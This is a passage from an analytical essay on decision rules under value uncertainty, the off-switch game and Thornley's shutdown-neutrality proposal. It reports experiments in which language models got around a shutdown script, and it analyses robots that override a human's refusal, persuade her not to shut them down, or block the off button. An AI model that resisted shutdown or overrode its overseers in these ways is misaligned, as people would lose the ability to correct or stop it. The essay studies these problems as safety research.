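This requires only a small change to the mathematics. We include the owner's values u in the description of each outcome and define a single known function that maps each pair (u, h), where h is the course of events, to the number u(h). Murphy then picks the owner's values along with the facts. If the facts are certain, this is maxmin over a set of candidate values, and the candidates still need a common unit and a common zero.

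We can now apply the update to the garden with the poorer compromise C*, which scores 4 under both candidates. The plan was to build the playground (A) with probability 4/9 and leave the garden wild (B) with probability 5/9. Suppose the coin flip selects the playground. The wild-garden branch was worth nothing under r1 but 5/9 × 8, or 4.44, under r2, so 4.44 becomes r2's constant. Building the playground is then worth 4.44 under both candidates, while switching to C* is worth 1.78 under r1 and 6.22 under r2. The assistant keeps to the plan because the playground has the higher worst case.

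If there is one owner who cares about nature, though, the 4.44 is credit for a garden the owner will never have. Anyone who thought the assistant should reconsider after the toss will see this as a flaw in the update. The update implements resolute choice, but it isn't an independent argument for resolute choice.

### Does learning about values pay?

The same discussion raised the worry that such an agent would see no point in learning what people value. If Murphy always picks the worst values, perhaps learning can only rule out the better ones.

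Whether this is right depends on the evidence. In the original garden, the assistant can guarantee 5 by doing half of each (C). Suppose it can first ask someone whether the garden is for use or for nature, then build the playground or leave the garden wild according to the answer.

| Plan | Lowest value under r1 | Lowest value under r2 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose C without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
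| Follow an owner who answers truthfully | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Follow a neighbour who is right 80% of the time | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Follow someone who might say anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Murphy can choose the owner's values but can't make a truthful owner lie. The owner's answer therefore rules out one candidate for those values, and the assistant would give up as much as 3 points to hear it.

The neighbour's answer is worth up to 1.4 points, even though it eliminates neither candidate. An assistant that allowed every w from 0 to 1 and used Bayes' rule could learn nothing from imperfect evidence. The infra-Bayesian update differs because, after the neighbour says "use", it still counts the cases in which the answer would have been "nature", which are worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 under r2. The playground then guarantees 6.4 and C only 4, so the assistant builds the playground.

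The worry is justified when any answer is possible under both candidates and the assistant has no probabilities for the answers. No answer can then rule out either candidate, so the assistant's best guarantee remains 5 and it won't give up anything to ask.

Even truthful answers can be worthless to a worst-case agent. Suppose the candidates are r2 and r3, where r3 describes the owner who wanted to sell the land and gives A, B and C scores of −50, −50.2 and −50.1. The assistant can guarantee −50 by building the playground, and asking can't improve that guarantee because the answer might be r3. It would therefore not give up even 0.01 points to ask, and would build the playground even though, under r2, the playground is worth 0 and the wild garden is worth 8.

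With a classical mixture, r3 no longer stops the assistant from asking. Suppose the assistant gives r3 a probability of 5% and otherwise has Knightian uncertainty between r1 and r2. If it doesn't ask, its best guarantee is about 2.2, from choosing C, the same as when the weight on r3 was capped at 5%. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, the guarantee is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.1. Asking is now better because r3 lowers every plan's guarantee by nearly the same amount, but this approach requires someone to supply the 5% probability.

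### What the regret bounds cover

Theorems about infra-Bayesian learning use a modest benchmark, V*, which is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees if the true hypothesis is known. Regret over T rounds is T·V* minus the agent's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds V*. Appel and Kosoy point out that when several partial descriptions of the world are true at once, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

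They prove bounds of this kind for learning over repeated episodes. With S states, A actions and episodes of length H, regret after T episodes grows at most like H·√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give a fast one for a narrower problem, in which the possible actions and outcomes form balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. Its regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. The learner doesn't need to discover every outcome a hypothesis allows, because possibilities that the adversary never uses don't add to its regret.

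Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1) instead of a ball, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

These results don't carry over to hidden values. Suppose the assistant lays out a new plot every year for the same owner, who never comments. If r1 and r2 are separate hypotheses, V* is 10 or 8, and the assistant can't learn which from its observations. As the section on decision rules showed, every policy has a regret of at least 4 under one of the two hypotheses, so total regret can reach 4T whatever the algorithm. If we instead put r1 and r2 into one hypothesis and let Murphy choose between them, V* is 5, and an assistant that chooses C every year has no regret, even though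 it lays out the same gardens under both descriptions. A low regret bound is informative about the owner's values only if the agent's observations can distinguish the candidates.

### Experiments with bandits

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They tested it mainly on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that pay off with unknown probabilities. Given a single a-measure, their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

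In one test, the chance of a reward lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if arm 1 kept being rewarded more often, because past rewards carry no information about the next one. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one corner of the allowed range, where each arm's chance is at its lowest or highest value. Such an agent chooses arm 1 only if it is certain that arm 1's chance is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4, the one corner of the four where arm 1 is better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

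In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was more likely to give the reward and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
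|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world, a stricter benchmark than V*. The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it gave up nearly all the available gain to avoid a trap that was usually absent. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls.

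The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior was. The figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm lost 9.6 on average in a risky world and gained 0.4 in a safe one, so pulling it is worthwhile only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian that put this probability at 5% would have avoided the arm once it knew which arm gave the higher reward. The experiment shows that a worst-case agent is protected against a dangerously optimistic prior, but a mildly cautious prior would have given much the same protection.

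Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. The agent handles only a finite number of outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems in which the state never changes. It also sees its reward after every pull, so the experiments test uncertainty about facts, not values.

### Worst cases in AIXI

Maxmin also appears in work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI normally maximises a reward signal, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to any continuous utility function over entire histories.

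The extension has to deal with hypotheses that stop making predictions, meaning that the probabilities they give to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Researchers often read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading it as ignorance about what happens next, so that each hypothesis corresponds to a credal set containing every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. They evaluate policies with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value that here equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set, so maximising it is a maxmin rule.

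If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. AIXI's usual value function is then already a worst-case value. With other rewards, reading the end of predictions as death or as ignorance can recommend different actions. In one example, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance of ending predictions and otherwise earns 2. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2^t. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of action 2 to 4/3. The worst-case rule therefore prefers action 2, even though action 1 is better if stopping means death.

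The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a non-negative utility function from below, with estimates that never fall, a program can approximate the worst-case value in the same way. The usual value function doesn't always have this property when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter say their reading doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Their agent also knows its utility function throughout and is ignorant only of how the history will continue.

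### Would its utility function make sense to people?

Another worry from the online discussion is that the utility function that makes a worst-case agent behave well might look strange to people, who would then struggle to check it.

Suppose an owner is choosing between tender flowers, worth 10 without frost and 0 with it, and shrubs worth 4 in any weather. The owner puts the chance of frost at one half, so the flowers are worth 5 on average and the owner would plant them. An infra-Bayesian assistant that allows any chance of frost from 0.3 to 0.7 judges the flowers by the worst case, values them at 3, and plants shrubs. To make it plant flowers, someone would have to raise their frost-free score above 13.3, which overstates how much the owner likes them.

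So the worry applies if designers choose the utility function to produce the right behaviour. If the assistant instead learns that the flowers are worth 10, its utility function looks normal but it acts more cautiously than the owner would. Likewise, the values an observer infers from the owner's planting depend on the decision rule the observer attributes to the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem of separating values from planning.

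The update can also produce misleading values. After the coin picks the playground and the assistant rescales its set, the constant for r2 is 10. The playground then has a value of 10 under r2, even though an owner with those values gets nothing from it. The constant doesn't change how r2 ranks the options, but it means that the value doesn't measure how good the playground is.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

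Infra-Bayesianism belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents that could support AI alignment. In her 2023 account of the agenda, she says little about imprecise user values. She calls an AI aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility under the user's beliefs, which assumes that the user has a single utility function. Kosoy thinks it is confused to object that people don't have utility functions, because asking whether an AI is aligned already presupposes that people have fairly well-defined values. She prefers to start with this simple model, but allows that it might need to be extended for people who are made up of several agents or whose preferences change over time.

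The agenda does discuss "hidden rewards", which depend on things the agent can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. In that case the utility function is known and the state of the world is hidden.

Kosoy proposes that an AI learn what its user values by inferring a utility function from the user's policy, then pursue that function with greater computing power. The AI would use only the user's past, so that it has no incentive to change the user. A candidate function scores well if it is simple and only a complex program could match the user's performance on it. A function that rewards whatever the user does scores poorly because it is about as complex as the user's behaviour. A function under which the user always does the worst thing also scores poorly, because even a trivial program would do at least as well. Kosoy therefore disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion.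 But her measure excludes the second function by favouring explanations in which people are good at getting what they value, which is an assumption about how people plan.

It is unclear how far the measure narrows down the candidates. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function up to local changes of scale. She later accepted that this was false as stated, though other versions may hold. She also expects the inference to be precise only for users who are already close to optimal and so have little to gain from help. For everyone else, errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefits of pursuing it more effectively.

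Kosoy also counts functions that score close to the best as candidates, so the AI might be left with several if its owner is undecided. Murphy could then choose from that set, though the agenda doesn't propose this. Kosoy's utility functions all take values between 0 and 1, so the candidates would share a range. As with min-max normalisation, that wouldn't show that the difference between 0 and 1 matters equally under each of them.

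## Deferring to humans and accepting shutdown

An assistant that is unsure which of several candidates describes its owner's values can often ask the owner, or at least let the owner stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has a reason to do so. In the game, the robot's only goal is to maximise a human's utility. It is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can take the action at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human, who knows U, to let it go ahead or switch it off. Taking the action at once covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

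A rational human approves the action unless U is negative, so proposing it is worth the larger of U and 0. Write Δ for what the robot expects to gain by proposing the action instead of taking the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average can't be lower than 0 or the average of U. The gain comes from the bad cases that the human vetoes if the action looks good on average, and from the good cases that she approves if it looks bad on average. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, Δ grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and shrinks as the mean moves away from 0.

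An agent can replace a prior over reward functions with its mean only if it can't learn about values before it acts, and the human's decision gives it a chance to learn. If the robot treats the off switch as a random event, it has no incentive to defer. Proposing the action would then be worth p·E[U], where p is the fixed probability that the action goes ahead, and this is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

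The incentive also disappears if the robot is certain of U. It then gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their model of human error, the human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy her decisions are. She errs less often as the stakes rise. Whether the robot defers depends on how its uncertainty compares with β. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

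### Asking about a hotel

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with an example that Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* and uses to criticise the theorem. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking has an expected value of 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

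Suppose that asking Alice lowers her payoff by c, because it interrupts her, and that Rob knows the range from −40 to 60 but has no prior over it.

| Option | Expected value with the uniform prior | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −40 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ask Alice | 18 − c | −c | c |

With the uniform prior, Rob asks when c is below 8. Under maxmin, Rob does nothing if c is positive, so it would give up a hotel that Alice might love rather than interrupt her even briefly. Under minimax regret, Rob asks when c is below 40.

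That last figure falls if Rob can randomise. Booking with probability 0.6 and otherwise doing nothing has an expected regret of at most 24, so Rob asks only if c is below 24. Asking is also worth at most 24 to any Bayesian whose beliefs stay within the range. Only a Bayesian who puts probability 0.6 on −40 and 0.4 on 60, and so values both booking and doing nothing at 0, would value asking that highly. If c lies between 24 and 40, a minimax-regret Rob that can't randomise therefore asks even though no prior within the range would justify it.

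Maxmin makes Rob so passive partly because Rob knows so little. Suppose instead that the booking is worth either 60 or −40, and that the probability of 60 is between 0.2 and 0.7. Asking is then worth at least 0.2 × 60 = 12 before subtracting its cost c, and doing nothing is still worth 0, so a maxmin Rob asks whenever c is below 12.

Under maxmin, whether a robot asks its owner or does nothing can also depend on how bad doing nothing might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to 0 in every case. Suppose instead that if Alice needs the hotel, doing nothing leaves her on the street, which is worth −70, while booking is worth −10. If she doesn't need it, doing nothing is worth 0 and booking is worth −40. Booking is still either 60 better or 40 worse than doing nothing, but the worst values are now −40 for booking, −70 for doing nothing and −10 − c for asking. A maxmin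 Rob therefore asks as long as c is below 30.

### Free questions and correct answers

If asking loses no value and Alice answers correctly, asking gives her max(U, 0). No other option does better for any candidate value of U, so asking is never worse under any prior or set of priors. Maximality therefore permits asking, and its largest regret is 0. Under maxmin, asking and doing nothing tie at 0, so Rob might still do nothing, but it won't book without asking.

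Neth argues that an AI might not value learning about human preferences. Agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes pay to avoid information, as Bradley and Steele showed with their urns. So do agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may refuse free information if it isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth thinks a sophisticated AI would have such doubts, because exact updating is often too hard to compute and any physical system can malfunction.

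These problems arise when an agent hears an answer and then chooses for itself. In the off-switch game, Rob carries out Alice's decision, so it doesn't have to update on the answer and has no later choice of its own to distrust. Neth accepts in a footnote that if Alice's answer takes effect automatically, Rob could refuse to defer because answers might be misleading. A correct answer would be harmless even if Rob chose again afterwards, because it settles whether U is negative, and the same action is then best under every candidate. An aversion to learning is therefore a serious problem only when answers give partial or unreliable evidence about values.

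Neth also objects that Alice's answer can mislead Rob, because she might lie or deceive herself, or he might mishear her. In Neth's example, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

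An agent can value information about someone's preferences without being willing to defer to that person. At ε = 2%, Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer, provided that it could book anyway. If Alice refuses, there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking would gain her 45 on average if she would like it and lose her 5 on average if she wouldn't, so Rob books despite her refusal.

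Without a prior, the decision rules differ as much when answers are unreliable as when asking carries a penalty. The table gives the error rate below which Rob asks, assuming that asking carries no penalty and Rob can't randomise.

| Rule | Hotel worth −40 to 60 | Hotel worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, uniform prior | 31% | 1.2% |
| Maxmin | never, if any error is possible | never, if any error is possible |
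| Minimax regret | 67% | 11% |

At the 67% figure, Rob asks Alice even though she is wrong more often than right, because her unreliable answers substitute for a coin toss, which spreads the regret across the good and bad cases. If Rob can toss a coin itself, it asks Alice some or all of the time when her answers are better than chance, and never otherwise.

Neth gets the 1.2% threshold by assuming that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel worth 90 as about one worth 1. Under the noise model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, most of her mistakes are about hotels that matter little to her, and Rob would still ask at an overall error rate of nearly 8%. This makes the example less alarming, but Neth could choose a prior that makes Rob more confident, and a smaller error rate would then stop it asking.

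Neth accepts that a robot with a sensible prior can reasonably refuse to defer to someone who is probably wrong. But the game was meant to avoid having to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over people's preferences may be just as hard. He imagines the robot, Rob, carrying out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Rob won't ask people first if it is confident enough in the plan and distrusts the answers it might get.

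Dropping the prior doesn't fully solve this problem, because the robot still has to decide which values are possible. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −1 and 99. The largest regret from booking is 1, so if more than about 1% of answers are wrong, Rob books without asking even under minimax regret. An imprecise robot defers more than a confident Bayesian only if it allows that its plan could be seriously harmful.

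A rational and honest human can also give the wrong answer if she knows less than the robot. Rob may know that every other hotel is full while Alice thinks she can find a cheaper one. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show that when each side has private information, even an AI that shares a rational human's goals will sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play. They also find that allowing limited communication can make the AI defer less, although it never lowers the expected payoff the two share.

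### Forced choices that look like mistakes

So far Alice has had a single utility for the hotel. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a human with several utility functions that may conflict. In this version of the game, the human sends the robot a record of her choices, which the robot uses to update a probability distribution over her utility functions. The robot can then replace the status quo o with a new option x, keep o, or let her decide.

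They begin with one utility function and a human whose choices may include random noise. Their results match those of the original game. Deferring to a rational human is always optimal if the robot is uncertain about her utility. Deferring to a noisy human can be optimal only if the robot is uncertain, and even then it sometimes isn't. They also add a penalty for communication. A robot that is certain of the human's utility then never defers, even if she is rational.

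They tested these results in 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions to one another. The simulations support the case for representing uncertainty, but they don't test what Benavoli and colleagues say about incomparable options, because every simulated human had a single utility function.

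Their argument about incomparability starts from how developers train language models on human preferences. Annotators usually have to pick the better of two answers and can't say that neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone with two utility functions, forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the weight on the first function has mean t and standard deviation τ, the probability of choosing x over y is approximately

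Φ( [t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2] / (τ·|d1 − d2|) ),

where d1 and d2 are the advantages of x over y under the two functions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, a garden owner is torn between use and nature, with t = 0.45 and τ = 0.05. Forced to choose between the playground, which scores (10, 0), and the wild garden, which scores (0, 8), the owner picks the playground about 54% of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will conclude that the owner is careless or barely cares about the difference, but the choice matters a lot under both of the owner's utility functions. The owner always picks the playground with a hedge, which scores (11, 1), over the one without, because the hedge adds one point under both functions.

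An observer could use this contrast to tell conflicting values from carelessness, but only by looking at more than one kind of choice. A robot that mistakes the conflict for noise and is certain about the averaged utility function will refuse to defer, even though the owner is rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to answer that two options are incomparable. In a small demonstration, they recovered the shape of two utility functions from 100 choices of this kind among 60 options. Each function was identifiable only up to an increasing transformation, so such choices don't provide the common scale that maxmin and minimax regret need.

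The robot's payoff is then a list with one number for each utility function. One option dominates another if it is better under every utility function. The human accepts x if it dominates o and otherwise keeps o. Benavoli and colleagues state that no option dominates deferring to a rational human, whether or not the robot is uncertain about her utilities.

This is correct if the robot knows the utilities, because she would accept x if going ahead with it were better under every function. But the result doesn't always hold when the robot is uncertain and averages over the possibilities. Suppose a proposed change to the garden is equally likely to have effects of +10 on use and −1 on nature, or −1 on use and +10 on nature. The owner knows which case is real and refuses the change either way, because it makes something worse. Yet the robot expects an effect of +4.5 on both use and nature, so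 going ahead dominates asking.

Their proof applies the inequality behind the single-utility theorem to each function separately. That would work if the owner's decision always gave the larger value under every function, but no decision can do that when the functions conflict. The result holds again if the robot treats the two cases as separate candidates instead of averaging them, because in each case going ahead makes something worse than deferring would. Here a robot with Knightian uncertainty has a reason to respect a refusal that a Bayesian robot would override.

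Benavoli and colleagues also reply to Neth. They argue that a robot can use ordinary Bayesian learning to discover that a human's preferences are incomplete, so it doesn't need an imprecise learning method to learn imprecise preferences. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't address Neth's question about robots whose own beliefs are imprecise. Their model already treats misleading answers as noise, and it doesn't guarantee deference to a noisy human either. They accept that agents that might not update by Bayes' rule remain an open problem.

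### Having no preference about when to shut down

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to accept shutdown only if it cares about the human's utility. Elliott Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training has given the agent the wrong goals. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

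*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press it itself. If the agent prefers what it expects to do with the button unpressed to what happens after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

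If the agent's preferences were complete, any small improvement to one of the two prospects would end its neutrality, so Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is a possible sequence of the agent's states and actions that ends in shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Improving the longer trajectory then doesn't make the agent prefer it, just as a hedge didn't make the playground better than the wild garden.

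Thornley defines a lack of preference by behaviour: the agent chooses at random between the two options. This raises the worry that it will resist shutdown at random. He replies that a competent agent rarely chooses between certain lengths, because nearly every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown or use resources to resist it:

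| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions at each length separately. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip at both lengths. More generally, it never gives anything up just to shift probability from one length to another.

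Incomplete preferences are not enough to produce this behaviour. An agent that ranks options by unanimity across a set of utility functions leaves trajectories of different lengths unranked only if some functions score long trajectories higher and others score short ones higher. Suppose one function adds 10 points for a late shutdown and another adds 10 for an early one. Under the first, resisting shutdown scores 10.8 and allowing it scores 2.2. Under the second, resisting scores 2.8 and allowing scores 10.2. The two actions are unranked, so maximality would permit the agent to resist.

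Thornley fills this gap by adding the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes prefers not to give anything up to shift probability between them. In his example, an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and if you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. He expects ordinary training to teach this, because an assistant that bribes a barista to give it one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money.

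The coffee example is convincing because the two cups are equally good. It is weaker evidence about incomparable outcomes, where someone might reasonably settle on one and then give something up to get it. The condition also conflicts with the axioms behind the multi-utility theorem. Suppose an agent won't accept even a tiny loss to shift probability between short and long trajectories, in either direction. By continuity, the original and shifted lotteries must be equally good, and independence then makes the trajectories equally good too. Thornley's agent must therefore violate at least one of those axioms. This needn't make it incompetent, but designers can't expect this kind of neutrality to follow from giving an agent a set of candidate reward functions.

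### Training for neutrality

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward when it repeats a trajectory length, while hiding which lengths it chose before. For example, suppose an agent acts in two episodes and can earn 1 in each at either length, but earns only half as much in the second if it repeats the first length. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5. Flipping a fair coin each time to choose earns 1.75 on average, which is the best possible without memory. An agent that remembered its first choice could switch deliberately and earn 2, so the method has to hide earlier choices. Within each length, the agent still earns more by doing the task well.

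Thornley and his co-authors tried this on simple reinforcement-learning agents in 2025 and reported that it worked well. This is evidence that training can produce agents that choose randomly between lengths and act competently within each. It is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable agent would decline a real opportunity to protect itself, since that depends on the additional condition about what the agent would give up and on how the training generalises.

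Thornley acknowledges cases where neutrality doesn't prevent an agent from resisting shutdown. A paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the off button because the site is the most convenient. He suggests having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. He replies that it is easier for an agent to copy itself than to build a capable agent that lacks its neutrality, and that developers can watch for attempts to build one.

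The case is subtler if the agent would take successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful. It might then expect 10 paperclips at the late step, instead of 2, if it resists and survives. Neither action is now at least as good as the other at every length, so neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to resist with as little effort as possible, since surviving after little effort would be even better evidence of power. In his example, this kind of resistance raises the probability of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Successful resistance is therefore unlikely, but this relies on the agent finding a way to resist that takes little effort and is ineffective.

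Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Neutrality could do this. Suppose a house robot can spend an hour on maintenance that raises its chance of surviving the week from 50% to 99%. If a breakdown counts as shutdown and the maintenance has no other benefit, a neutral robot won't do it. Designers could instead count only deliberate shutdowns as ending a trajectory. A breakdown would then leave the robot on a long trajectory with nothing done, and it would be willing to spend time on maintenance to avoid that. The size of the tax therefore depends partly on what training teaches the agent to treat as the end of a trajectory.

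Thorstad also questions how much the theorem shows about the need for such a solution. An agent might prefer to keep running in general but still prefer to stop when someone asks, just as his dog prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Thornley thinks an aversion to resisting shutdown is a good first goal, but worries that training will fail to instil it because what counts as resistance depends on human preferences. For example, an agent may legitimately avoid shutdown by keeping its user happy, but not by manipulating them. He offers neutrality as a simpler, additional safeguard.

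### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues make the robot's preference to stop depend on the shutdown instruction and give that preference lexical priority. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers how well they perform its task only to break ties.

They first show that no fixed preference for staying on or shutting down can make the robot obey both instructions. Let g1 be the value of shutting down, g0 the value of staying on, and d the most the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. To obey "shut down" every time, the robot needs g1 > g0 + d. To obey "stay on" every time, it needs g0 > g1 + d. Since d is not negative, these can't both be true. The robot therefore needs a bonus for doing whatever the human has instructed.

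A finite bonus can still be too small. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 5, the robot can get more reward by disobeying once that lets it finish more than 20 extra tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because adding any task value to infinity gives infinity, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. Lexical priority avoids both problems. It also doesn't require measuring compliance and task value on a common scale, so the robot would obey no matter which candidate reward function is right.

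In experiments, some language models have avoided shutdown when their priorities were unclear. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction overrode all others reduced its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or by giving a reason for the shutdown.

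Thorstad takes these results as a reason to give clear instructions, and thinks they provide little evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The results do show that a model may put its task above an instruction to stop, which lexical priority would rule out. But writing "this takes priority" in a prompt doesn't give a model lexical preferences. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement such preferences and have not tested a robot that has them. They explain that learning them from examples would be difficult because, if the data don't record whether the human had asked for shutdown, the robot learns only whether people usually prefer it on or off. They suggest building in the priority and learning only the values that apply to the task.

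In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot knows the instruction and can definitely obey it. But if there is any chance that it missed an instruction, lexical priority could make it abandon all useful work to reduce that chance slightly. They recognise this danger for rules such as "do not kill", which could forbid a robot to drive because every journey carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

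Their model also assumes that the robot can't influence the human's instruction. If it could, "stay on" and "shut down" would tie on compliance, since it would obey either one perfectly, and it would prefer whichever let it do more for its task. A robot with useful work left would then have a reason to talk her out of saying "shut down". Thornley's neutrality is meant to remove this motive, since a neutral robot would not spend effort on persuasion that only changes how long it runs.

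## Limiting the harm done by a wrong reward

An off switch helps only if someone notices a bad plan in time. Designers can also try to limit in advance how much harm an agent does when its reward function is wrong. The reward function an agent optimises is a proxy reward, which stands in for what people value and may differ from it.

A natural criterion is that a policy should do acceptably under every reward function the proxy might stand for. Let R be the set of those functions, and let π0 be a reference policy, such as the way people usually do the task. We can call a policy π acceptable if

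V(π, r) ≥ V(π0, r) for every r in R.

In expectation, such a policy is at least as good as ordinary behaviour, whichever candidate is right. The candidates don't need a common scale, because shifting or rescaling r affects both sides in the same way. But the reference policy always passes this test, so the designer still needs a way to choose among the policies that pass. Many practical methods aim instead to keep V(π, r) above a minimum or the loss below a maximum, and those limits depend on the scale.

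A guarantee of this kind holds only for the reward functions in R. In the garden example, doing half of each guarantees a score of 5 if R contains only r1 and r2. If the owner actually wanted to sell the land, the same plan scores −50.1. To judge a safety method, we therefore have to work out which reward functions it guards against, which its designers may never have written down.

### The worst case behind a penalty

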